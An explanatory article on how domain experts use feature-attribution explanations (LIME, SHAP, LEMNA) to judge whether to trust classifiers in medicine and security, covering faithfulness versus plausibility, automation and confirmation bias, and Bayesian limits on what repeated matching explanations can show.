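# Trust calibration when experts check classifier explanations against what they know

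## What does it mean for an expert to check a classifier's explanation?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input to one of several categories, such as labeling a file as malware or harmless, or a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia or not. People who know the subject but did not build the model, such as malware analysts, radiologists and pathologists, often have to decide how far to trust it. One common way is to look at an explanation of the classifier's output, usually a ranking or map of the input features that influenced it, and ask whether those features should matter. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's trustworthiness for the task.

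*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such a check. A clinician uses a classifier to diagnose metabolic disorders from images. Some of the diagnoses come with heat maps that highlight build-ups of fat in the liver. The clinician recognises this as fatty liver, a known metabolic condition, possibly assumes that the classifier recognises it too, and trusts the classifier more from then on.

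That conclusion treats three questions as one: whether the patient really has the disorder, whether the pixels under the bright patch really drove the classifier's output, and whether the heat map fits medical knowledge. A bright patch in the right place seems to answer all three, but the clinician has answered only the last. Confirming the diagnosis takes evidence from outside the classifier, such as a biopsy. To find out whether the heat map describes the classifier, someone has to experiment on it, for instance by altering the liver region and checking whether the output changes.

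Even if the liver pixels did drive the output, the classifier may not have learned to detect fatty liver. A single pixel carries no meaning by itself, as Cinà and colleagues point out. "Fatty liver" is a pattern across many pixels, and a heat map gives a location without showing which pattern there made the difference. It could be the texture of fat or overall brightness. The clinician supplies the concept, and the paper's semantic match procedure is a way to test whether that concept belongs there.

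### From classifier to heat map

A classifier is a function that takes in numbers, such as pixel values, word counts or properties of a file, and outputs a score for each category, which can often be read as a probability. Developers train it by adjusting a model's internal parameters until its outputs agree with the labels on a large set of examples, and then measure its accuracy on examples they held back. The classifier can use any feature that predicts the label in the data, whether or not a specialist would use it.

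Experts check explanations because they can reveal faults that accuracy scores miss. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the category to be predicted. The correlation held in both the training data and the held-back data, so a classifier could exploit it and score well on both. If an explanation listed "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction, anyone who knows what an ID number is would see the problem at once.

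These explanations are mostly feature attributions, which give each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. A heat map shows these numbers as colours. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs and needs no access to its internal workings. For a single image, LIME works as follows.

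1. Divide the image into "super-pixels", which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. (In a text, the pieces are words.) Each piece can be present or absent, so a string of ones and zeros describes any altered version of the input.
2. Produce many altered versions by switching off pieces at random, which for an image means graying out patches, and run every version through the classifier.
3. Weight each version by its closeness to the original. A version that lacks two patches counts for more than a version that lacks thirty.
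4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from the presence or absence of the pieces, and allow it to use only a handful of them. Its weights are the explanation.

The fit minimizes the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all the altered versions z. f(z) is the classifier's score for a version, g(z) is the linear model's estimate of that score, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is a weight that shrinks as the distance D from the original grows, at a rate that σ sets. If the patch over the liver has a weight of 0.4 in the linear model, graying it out lowers the score by roughly 0.4, at least for images much like this one. The LIME paper gives the example of a flu diagnosis in which sneezing and headache count towards "flu" and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can check that short list against what doctors know about flu.

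Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model fitted to something more complicated will leave things out. If the classifier's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Some reasons also can't be divided into parts of the input. For example, no selection of image patches can show that a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their overall sepia tint. A LIME explanation is also local, so a feature that matters a great deal for one patient may matter little for the next. As a partial check, one can measure how well the linear model reproduced the classifier's scores on the altered versions of the input and show the user that figure next to the explanation.

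*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a calculation from game theory. SHAP starts from the classifier's average output, reveals the input's features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order of revealing the features. The resulting numbers add up exactly to the difference between the average output and the classifier's output for that input.

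In a made-up case with two features, the average score is 10%. It is 40% given only feature A, 20% given only feature B, and 90% given both. A adds 30 points when it comes first and 70 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 50 points. B adds 10 or 50, so its value is 30. Together they account for the 80 points between 10% and 90%. With many features there are too many combinations to compute, so practical versions estimate the values, often by treating the features as independent. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression returns SHAP values under one particular weighting of the altered versions, with no penalty for using many pieces.

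### Faithful and plausible

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model does, and its plausibility is how well it agrees with what a knowledgeable person expects. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that an explanation can have either one without the other. The examples below come from their paper and from the LIME paper.

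| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A classifier diagnoses flu from sneezing and headache, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache. | A classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and the explanation highlights the snow. |
| Unfaithful | A second program, trained on justifications that people wrote, produces a sensible reason for an output that the classifier reached in some other way. | An explanation program highlights random punctuation marks that had no part in the output. |

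Cases like the snow one make checking worthwhile. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Snow is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to it. They also found a shortcut they hadn't planted. A classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism got 94% of held-back messages right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. A person doesn't need to know theology to recognize this problem.

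An expert looking at an explanation can tell whether it is plausible but not whether it is faithful. An analyst who sees highlighted punctuation, for example, may well blame the classifier for a fault of the explanation program. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing faithfulness. They reason that these judgements measure plausibility, and that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. This rule concerns what experts can know. Experiments are needed to show whether plausibility or faithfulness actually sways them.

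They suggest that the worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An absurd explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious.

Real explanations seldom fit neatly into one cell of the table. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation simpler than the model will be faithful everywhere, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. The table also leaves out a separate question, whether the output is correct. For a photograph containing an acoustic guitar, the top label from Google's Inception network was "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier despite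 the error, because it shows that the mistake was reasonable.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

Whether more trust is a good outcome depends on what trust means. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated systems, define it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, so an operator can trust a system and still not rely on it, for example because there is no time to switch it on.

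Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the system's capability, leads to misuse, while too little trust leads to disuse, where people reject help that would have been good. Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Trust has poor resolution if large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when an analyst trusts a classifier that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. It has low specificity if the analyst trusts the system as a whole, even though it handles one family of malware well and another badly.

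Specificity matters in daily work because an expert usually faces one output at a time. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, therefore treat calibration as case-by-case and distinguish it from raising trust. Displaying a high accuracy figure may make people trust every output more without helping them identify the ones they should doubt.

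A person's trust can match how trustworthy a system is and still rest on bad reasons. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the trust would change if the system became better or worse at its job. The paper's example of failure is trust based on a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to occur together because well-funded projects can pay for both, but a user won over by the interface would go on trusting if the model got worse. Similarly, if the clinician's trust rested on the heat maps alone, it would stay the same if the classifier were replaced by a worse one whose heat maps still lit up over the liver. That trust would be unwarranted even if the original classifier were excellent.

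The same paper requires people to specify what they trust a system to do, which it calls the contract. "I trust this classifier" is incomplete, but "I trust it to detect this disorder in patients like the ones it was trained on" could turn out to be true or false. Warranted trust can be extrinsic or intrinsic. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, such as results on test cases that resemble the cases to come. Intrinsic trust comes from its reasoning process, and requires both that the user understands how the model really reasons and that this reasoning matches the user's prior idea of good reasoning. For explanations, the first condition requires faithfulness and the second requires plausibility. An expert who checks an explanation against domain knowledge is testing the second condition and usually assuming the first.

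### Confirmation bias and automation bias

Two well-known biases could lead an expert to make that assumption too easily. One is confirmation bias, a term Nickerson (1998) uses in *Confirmation Bias* for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, usually without noticing. People under its influence may still consider contrary evidence, but they are more likely to discredit it or explain it away.

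Automation bias is a tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the usual definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), the effect on doctors is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

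The definitions of automation bias and confirmation bias overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", which closely resembles confirmation bias. The difference is that an expert with automation bias favors the machine's opinion, whatever they believed beforehand, while an expert with confirmation bias favors their own.

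When the classifier and the expert agree, automation bias and confirmation bias both lead the expert to accept the output easily, so an observer can't tell which one is at work. The two biases lead to different responses when the classifier contradicts the expert. Suppose a pathologist judges a tissue sample benign and the classifier labels it malignant. Automation bias would lead the pathologist to give way, while confirmation bias would lead them to find a reason to dismiss the output. Either response may happen to be correct, since the bias lies in how the pathologist reached it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways confirmation bias does harm in medicine. Doctors reject correct advice that conflicts with their view, and when doctor and system make the same mistake, their agreement hides it, which the paper calls false confirmation.

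Explanations complicate the prediction a little, because an expert who reads one may want to protect two beliefs, one about the case and one about the classifier. For example, the clinician with the liver images, now convinced that the classifier is good, might see a heat map that highlights the edge of the scan. Confirmation bias in favour of the classifier would lead the clinician to excuse the map as a glitch, or to find a medical reason why the edge might matter. A colleague who had distrusted the classifier from the start would take the same map as proof that the classifier is unreliable.

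## How do analysts use explanations to decide whether to trust a classifier?

Security researchers who present a new classifier often explain a few of its outputs, point out features that a specialist would recognize, and conclude that analysts have reason to trust it. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) made an early and unusually thorough version of this argument in *LEMNA*. LEMNA (local explanation method using nonlinear approximation) is a relative of LIME designed for security data. They tested whether LEMNA's explanations were faithful to the classifier before citing their plausibility as a reason to trust it.

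Guo and colleagues applied it to five classifiers. One labels PDF files as malware or harmless, using 135 features such as whether the file contains JavaScript. The other four find where functions begin in compiled programs. A compiled program is a long string of bytes with no labels, so analysts who want to know what a suspicious program does must first work out where each function starts. Compilers can rearrange code to make it run faster, and Guo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of four optimization levels, from O0 (lowest) to O3 (highest). At every level, the classifier found at least 98.8% of the function starts in the test data.

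### How LEMNA produces an explanation

LIME assumes that the classifier behaves roughly linearly near the input and that features contribute independently. Guo and colleagues argue that both assumptions often fail in security, because the boundary between two categories can bend sharply even close to the input, and a byte's meaning depends on the bytes around it. LEMNA keeps LIME's general procedure, using 500 altered versions of each input in these experiments, but the simpler model it fits to the results differs from LIME's in two ways.

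- **A mixture of regressions.** LEMNA fits several linear models at once, here six, in the form y = Σ πₖ(βₖx + εₖ). βₖ holds the feature weights of the k-th linear model, πₖ is that model's share of the mixture, and εₖ is an error term. Several straight lines can follow a bent boundary that a single line would cut across.
- **Fused lasso.** Within each linear model, the differences between neighbouring weights must add up to no more than a limit S: Σⱼ |βₖⱼ − βₖ₍ⱼ₋₁₎| ≤ S. A small S makes neighbouring features rise and fall together, so LEMNA tends to select them as a group. In a product review, for example, it can select the phrase "not worth the price" where a method that treats words separately might select only "not".

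Guo and colleagues set S to 0.0001 for program bytes and to 10,000 for the PDF features, which are relatively independent of one another. The higher value in practice switches the constraint off.

LEMNA fits the mixture by assigning each altered version of the input to one of the linear models and refitting each model to the versions assigned to it. It repeats these steps until the result settles. It then takes the linear model that best approximates the classifier around the original input and reports the features with the largest weights.

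### Three tests of faithfulness

Guo and colleagues first compared the scores predicted by LEMNA's mixture model to the classifier's real scores. LEMNA's typical error was between 0.01 and 0.02 for the function-start classifiers, while LIME's was between 0.15 and 0.18. The gap was smaller for PDF files, where LEMNA's error was 0.026 and LIME's was 0.118.

A good fit doesn't guarantee that the selected features are the ones that matter, so they also ran three tests on the features. Each test builds a new input and checks whether the classifier still gives the original label.

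| Test | New input | Result if the explanation is faithful | Result with the top five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | The original input with the selected features switched off | The label changes | The function-start classifiers kept the original label in 25% of cases or fewer |
| Transplant | A random input from the opposite category, with the selected features copied into it | The new input takes the original label | 75% of the PDF test cases switched label |
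| Keep only | The selected features, with random values everywhere else | The label stays the same | The label stayed the same in 85% to 90% of cases |

The first result is notable because five bytes are only 2.5% of the 200 that the function-start classifiers can read at a time. With 25 features instead of five, the O0 classifier gave the original label in 5.8% of removal tests, 93.9% of transplant tests, and 98.0% of keep-only tests. LIME did worse throughout, and for PDF files its selections were no better than random ones.

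These tests don't rely on expert opinion, so they supply the evidence of faithfulness that an expert can't get by looking at an explanation. One limit is that blanking out five bytes creates a program that a compiler wouldn't produce, and the classifier may treat damaged code differently from real code. Another is that LEMNA's explanations can vary. *Position* (Li and Gadyatskaya, 2024), a review of explanation methods for malware detection, cites a later evaluation in which LEMNA scored below 0.5 for stability, a measure of how consistent explanations are for identical or similar inputs.

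### The argument from golden rules

Guo and colleagues argue that high accuracy alone does not establish trust, because the training data may not cover all the inputs the classifier will receive. They say a reliable classifier "should at least capture the well-known heuristics" of its field. Reverse engineers, the analysts who work out what compiled programs do, have many such heuristics for spotting function starts and treat some as "golden rules".

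The best-known rule concerns a pair of instructions, "push ebp; mov ebp, esp" (55 89 e5 in bytes), which open a function by saving the previous function's place in memory and setting up its own. In the paper's O0 example, the classifier marks the byte 55 as a function start, and the bytes LEMNA highlights match this opening. In the O1 example, a function starts directly after c3, the "return" instruction that usually ends the previous function. In the O2 and O3 examples, LEMNA highlights the padding that compilers insert to align functions in memory.

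Guo and colleagues list other patterns separately as new knowledge. A utility function called _start always begins with the bytes 31 ed 5e. The byte 31 is common in the middle of functions, so it is weak evidence of a function start by itself, and LEMNA attributes the detection to the two bytes after it. In another pattern, the program loads a constant and then subtracts either the same constant or one smaller by three. This happens only at the start of two obscure utility functions. Nobody would compile such patterns by hand, but a reverse engineer who sees one can understand why it works.

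Both groups of examples count in the classifier's favour. If the explanation of a correct output is familiar, the classifier has learned a known rule, and if it is unfamiliar but makes sense, the classifier has learned something new. Only an explanation that made no sense to an expert would count against it, and there are none among the paper's examples of correct outputs. That absence is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues chose the examples. They grouped identical explanations and picked the cases they considered most representative, 15 for the function-start classifiers and four for PDF files, while the O0 test data alone contained 25,040 sequences. The paper has no count of how often an explanation matched a known rule.

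It does report how often the rules apply. At O0, 95% of functions begin with 55 89 e5. At O1, 74% end with a return instruction. At O2 and O3, only about 30% of functions match the well-known rules, because heavy optimization makes the code more varied. These figures describe the programs, not the explanations, but they limit how much of the classifier's behavior an analyst can check against the golden rules. The O2 classifier found 98.8% of function starts, so for at least two thirds of the functions it must have relied on something other than a golden rule. An analyst who trusted it because of the padding example would be generalizing from the minority of functions where reverse engineers already know what to look for.

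An explanation that matches what experts know can show that a classifier uses a sensible rule, but not that the rule gives the right answer for a particular file. Experts know that malicious PDF files often contain JavaScript, and LEMNA showed that the PDF classifier had learned this. But the classifier also labeled a harmless file as malware because it contained JavaScript, and passed a malicious file in which the JavaScript features were zero. The explanations of these errors are as plausible as those of the correct outputs because the classifier followed the same rule each time.

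Guo and colleagues also used explanations of errors to repair the classifiers, a use that depends less on an expert's impression.

 

When LEMNA traced an error to a misleading pattern, the researchers generated a few extra training examples with random values in place of that pattern and retrained the classifier. For code compiled at optimization level O3, missed function starts fell from 83 to 15 and false ones from 41 to 39. For PDF files, missed malware fell from 28 to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. Retraining would probably have helped less if the explanations had pointed to the wrong features.

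### Was anyone's trust measured?

Guo and colleagues write that LEMNA helps to establish trust, but no analysts took part in their study, so the claim is a prediction about how analysts would react to the examples. Claims like this are common in the field. Li and Gadyatskaya point out that case studies can present an explanation as understandable without measuring how well anyone understands it. They found only one expert evaluation of explanations for malware detection, and it had a single participant.

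*UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) presents a detector for previously unseen network attacks. A hundred anomaly detectors, trained only on harmless traffic, flag suspicious connections, and a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) then refines the results. On one benchmark, this second stage cut the false alarm rate from 11.34% to 0.18%. Alzubi and Stahl used LIME to explain the random forest. For correctly detected attacks, LIME repeatedly highlighted features such as the variance of packet lengths. They took this as evidence that the classifier relies on meaningful signs of abnormal traffic rather than spurious correlations, and concluded that the explanations support analyst trust.

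Alzubi and Stahl tested no analysts either, and one of their findings weakens the argument. Attacks that the classifier missed also came with interpretable explanations. They reasonably see this as useful for debugging, but it means that an analyst can't tell right outputs from wrong ones by whether the explanation is sensible. They did measure faithfulness for a different kind of explanation, a single decision tree that reproduced more than 99% of the random forest's outputs. That figure doesn't measure the faithfulness of the LIME explanations, and neither kind of explanation covers the hundred detectors in the first stage.

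Analysts can also use explanations to search for faults in a classifier. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) uses TRUSTEE, a tool that summarizes an opaque model as a decision tree, to look for malware classifiers that rely on artifacts, also called shortcuts.

### Turning the check into a score

Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, measure how often explanations match expert knowledge, which hand-picked examples can't show. They work on intrusion detection, where a classifier looks for attacks in network traffic. For each type of attack, they listed a set F of features that ought to matter, based on two public knowledge bases, MITRE ATT&CK for attack techniques and MITRE D3FEND for defences. They then compared F with E, the k features that SHAP ranked highest for a given output, and computed three scores.

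- Feature alignment precision, |E ∩ F| / |E|, is the share of the explanation's features that are in the expected set.
- Feature alignment recall, |E ∩ F| / |F|, is the share of the expected set that appears in the explanation.
- Feature alignment F1, 2|E ∩ F| / (|E| + |F|), combines the two.

Suppose the expected set for an attack has ten features, and three of SHAP's top five are among them. Precision is 3/5 = 0.6, recall is 3/10 = 0.3, and F1 is 6/15 = 0.4. If the analyst looks at the top ten features and finds one more match, precision falls to 0.4, recall rises to 0.4, and F1 stays at 0.4.

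Real scores were lower. With the top five features, average precision was 0.30 for a deep neural network, 0.17 for a hybrid network and 0.09 for a random forest. Even the best model had an average of only about 1.5 expected features in its top five. Alquliti and colleagues give no figure for chance, but the software that prepared their dataset produces 84 traffic features, so a randomly chosen feature would be in a ten-feature expected set about 12% of the time. The deep neural network did clearly better than that, while the random forest may have done no better than chance.

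This doesn't show that the random forest is a bad detector. All three models had detected attacks well in earlier studies. The random forest could be using valid features that the knowledge bases omit, or it could be using shortcuts, and the score can't distinguish the two. For two types of attack, bots and infiltration, the expected set was empty, so recall was zero whatever the classifier did. Alquliti and colleagues suggest that consistently low scores may be a reason to revise the expected sets. That is sensible if the sets are incomplete, but revising them to fit the explanations will raise the score without improving the classifier.

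High scores also need care, because they measure plausibility on the assumption that SHAP is faithful to the classifier. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features can credit features the model never uses. It also divides credit among redundant features, so a feature with three redundant copies keeps only a quarter of its credit. An expected feature could therefore enter the top five without affecting the classifier, or drop out even though the classifier depends on it.

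### What analysts say they want

In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, including analysts, engineers, developers and managers. Most liked the idea of explanations, and 15 thought highlighted features would help. Ten wanted explanations to judge whether a model was correct, and some described comparing the model's reasoning with their own, the same check Guo and colleagues had in mind. One developer imagined a security expert telling a machine-learning expert that the network was learning something it should not.

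Nine wanted explanations to help them understand the attack itself. One manager said that a highlighted characteristic would become something to look out for in future. This is a good reason to want explanations, but analysts who learn from a classifier which features matter can't then treat their agreement with it about those features as independent evidence that it is trustworthy.

Practitioners also wanted information that feature attributions don't provide. A manager compared machine-learning alerts to a car's "check engine" light, which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it. Analysts want to know who is attacking and why, whether the attack resembles earlier ones, and which addresses or ports to block. Some worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. But they cared more about whether a tool was right than about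 explanations, and said that too many false alarms would make them or their customers abandon it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) similarly notes that earlier studies of practitioners attribute the low adoption of machine learning to unreliable alarms and to models that security teams can't test adequately.

In a larger study, *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organization's systems for attacks, and interviewed 24 analysts. The participants also preferred context and evidence to a bare result, and were consistently willing to accept outputs from a less accurate system if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do at work, but this is worrying because it suggests that analysts can let a plausible explanation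 make up for poor performance. Rastogi and colleagues warn that junior analysts in particular might blindly trust an authoritative-looking explanation that they don't fully understand, while senior analysts might ignore one that seems too simple.

Analysts may not look at explanations when they are busy. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added SHAP explanations to a malware classifier that a team of 11 analysts already used in their daily work. The researchers planned to measure trust with a questionnaire, but only one analyst completed it. According to software logs, analysts opened the new explanations in two of the eight incidents they escalated. Before the change, they had opened an older kind of explanation in two of nine.

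The explanations were in a separate program from the analysts' main dashboard, and some analysts had missed the training session. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise lists poor integration with existing tools among the most persistent barriers. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that they had also misunderstood the analysts' job. The analysts had to decide whether a file was dangerous, and they could inspect the file and consult several other detection systems. Working out why any one system had raised an alert was seldom the quickest way to decide, and the analysts seemed to trust the classifier already. The people who maintained the classifier were more interested in the explanations, since finding its mistakes was part of their work. In interviews, three of them said that the tool didn't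 show the classifier's confidence in an output, which they needed to judge it.

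## How much trust does a matching explanation justify?

An explanation that fits an expert's knowledge is evidence about the classifier, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose a radiologist wants to know whether a pneumonia classifier relies on signs of disease in the lungs or on a shortcut, such as a metal marker that one hospital places on its X-rays. (A real classifier could use both, but two clear-cut possibilities keep the arithmetic simple.) The radiologist looks at a heat map and finds the bright area over the cloudy part of the lung, where it ought to be. Bayes' rule then gives

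odds of valid reasons after the match = odds before the match × P(match | valid reasons) / P(match | shortcut)

How much a matching explanation should raise trust depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if the classifier uses valid reasons divided by the probability of a match if it uses a shortcut. If valid reasons would produce a match in 90% of cases and the shortcut would produce one in 30%, the ratio is 3. A radiologist who began at even odds that the classifier uses valid reasons should move to 3 to 1, or 75%. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) explain in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that a ratio above 1 should strengthen a belief, a ratio below 1 should weaken it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged.

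The top of the fraction is easy to think about, since a good classifier ought to have sensible explanations. The bottom is harder, because the radiologist has to imagine a classifier that looks for the marker and work out what its heat maps would look like.

A heat map might match a radiologist's expectations even if the classifier doesn't rely on the area it highlights. Suppose the explainer, the program that produces the heat maps, highlights the lungs in every chest X-ray whatever the classifier does. A radiologist who expects the lungs to be highlighted will then see a match whether or not the classifier relies on them, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The radiologist learns nothing about the classifier from the match, however exact it is, or from a hundred more like it. Some real explanation methods come close to this.

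### Why repeated matches stop helping

An expert rarely knows for certain whether an explainer is informative. The hypothetical numbers below illustrate how this uncertainty affects a series of matches. Let q be the chance that the explainer is uninformative, meaning that it produces a match whatever the classifier does. Let b be the chance, in each case, that an informative explainer still produces a match for a shortcut classifier, perhaps because the marker happens to lie next to the diseased area. Assume that a classifier with valid reasons always yields a match.

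A valid classifier then produces n matches in a row with probability 1. A shortcut classifier can do so if the explainer is uninformative, or if the explainer is informative but all n explanations match by chance. The total probability is q + (1 − q)bⁿ, so the likelihood ratio after n matches is 1 / (q + (1 − q)bⁿ). The table uses q = 0.2 and b = 0.3, and starts from even odds.

| Matches in a row | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the classifier uses valid reasons | The same chance if the explainer is certainly informative (q = 0) |
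|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 69% | 77% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 79% | 92% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 82% | 97% |
| 5 | 4.95 | 83% | 99.8% |
| 10 | just under 5 | 83% | over 99.99% |

The ratio can never exceed 1/q, which is 5. Five matches take the radiologist from 50% to 83%, and no number of further matches would reach 84%. Someone who ignored q and treated the five matches as independent would raise 1/0.3 to the fifth power, get a ratio of about 412, and be 99.8% sure. Someone who allowed for q but applied the single-match ratio of 2.27 to each of the five matches would get about 61, or 98%. Both calculations are wrong because the same explainer produces all the heat maps, so if it is uninformative for one X-ray, it is uninformative for the rest.

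By the fifth match, luck is no longer a serious worry. If the classifier does use the marker, there is a 99% chance that the explainer is uninformative. A sixth match would not help rule that out, but evidence about the explainer could. If tests brought q down from 0.2 to 0.02, the ceiling would rise from 5 to 50, and the same five matches would justify 98% confidence. Guo and colleagues ran tests of this kind on LEMNA by removing or transplanting the features it had selected.

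A second explainer may also help. If two explainers each had an independent 20% chance of being uninformative, both would be uninformative 4% of the time and the ceiling would rise to 25. If they always failed together, the ceiling would stay at 5. LIME and the usual ways of estimating SHAP values both feed the classifier altered versions of the input, so they may well share some failures. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that more varied evidence doesn't always confirm a hypothesis more strongly, although people widely assume it does.

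The ceiling holds even if the cases resemble one another. A shortcut classifier produces any run of matches with probability at least q, and a valid one does so with probability at most 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1/q. But the ceiling holds only if an uninformative explainer produces a match every time. If it produced an odd heat map for one X-ray in 20, a run of 30 matches would be some evidence that the explainer was informative, and the ratio would rise to about 20.

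A perfect record can also be suspicious. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse evidence that has a small chance of a hidden fault, using a police line-up as one example. They assume that a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not. They also assume that in a few line-ups, something about the procedure leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If this happens in only one line-up in 10,000, the probability of guilt is highest when five witnesses all pick the suspect, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Witnesses to a real crime often fail to recognize the culprit, so ten out of ten suggests a biased line-up.

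The same thing happens with explanations if a valid classifier sometimes yields a mismatch. If it yields a match in 90% of cases when the explainer is informative, and the other numbers stay the same, the likelihood ratio peaks at 3.5 after three matches, then falls to 2.4 after ten and 1.5 after twenty.

*Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, a reply on a statistics blog, describes the conclusions of Gunn and colleagues as mostly reasonable but exaggerated, and suggests that the line-up result depends heavily on an assumption of independence. The same concern is fair for explanations, because the ratio falls only if a valid classifier's mismatches occur roughly at random, so that a long run without one is surprising. If all the X-rays are much alike, a valid classifier might well produce a match on every one. An expert should therefore be more confident that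 repeated matches stop adding support for the classifier than that they start to count against it.

Whether 83% is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, gives a rule from decision theory under which a person should accept a hypothesis if its probability exceeds A / (A + R), where A is the harm from accepting it when it is false and R is the harm from rejecting it when it is true. If trusting a shortcut classifier would be nine times as bad as rejecting a valid one, the threshold is 90%. With a 20% chance that the explainer is uninformative, a radiologist who starts from even odds can't reach 90% by looking at more heat maps.

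### How many cases, and which ones?

Besides helping an expert decide between two kinds of classifier, matches can be used to estimate how often the explanations would match across all the cases the classifier will be used on. For this, the expert has to specify beforehand which cases count and what a match is. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels road scenes as safe or dangerous. The expert's expectation might apply to every image that contains both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, and a match might require at least 80% of the attribution to fall inside a box around the crossing. The proportion of those images that meet the requirement is the expectation's validity, a measure they take from earlier work.

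Suppose an expert draws 30 cases at random and finds no mismatch. If the true mismatch rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰, which equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, the true mismatch rate could still be almost one in ten. For n cases with no mismatch, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so the expert would need about 300 such cases to bring it down to 1%.

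Guo and colleagues suggest that developers group similar explanations first, because reading them one by one takes a long time. This saves work and misses little if someone then looks at every group and counts the cases in it. Someone who looks only at the most representative groups will skip the small, odd ones, and could easily miss a shortcut that affects one case in 50.

Hand-picked cases give no limit like the 9.5% above. Someone who picks the cases can find 30 matches whenever 30 exist, whatever the overall match rate, and can do so in good faith by looking for clear examples.

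Clear examples also tend to be easy ones, which are poor at separating valid reasons from shortcuts. The familiar signs all occur together, so almost any explanation will include one of them. For example, a function-start classifier might have learned to look for the byte 55 and ignore the two bytes that complete the standard opening. On a textbook function, the explanation would highlight 55, and a reverse engineer would probably accept it. The fault would show only where 55 appeared in the middle of a function. In the terms of the X-ray example, easy cases have a high b. If b is 0.9 instead of 0.3, five matches give a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4.95, and the radiologist's confidence rises from 50% to only 60%.

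The classifier may also treat hard cases differently from easy ones. At the higher optimization levels, the well-known rules cover only about 30% of functions. If an expert drew 30 of these covered functions at random and every explanation matched, the mismatch rate among covered functions would probably be below 10%. The other 70% of functions would remain untested, so the mismatch rate over all functions could still be as high as 73%.

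A function-start classifier can apply a sensible rule where it doesn't hold, as the PDF classifier did when it treated JavaScript as a sign of malware. Padding between functions can signal that a new one is about to start, but compilers also put the same padding instruction inside functions to align smaller blocks of code. In two of the errors that Guo and colleagues analysed, padding inside a function led the classifier to report a function start that didn't exist.

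### How far can prior knowledge justify trust?

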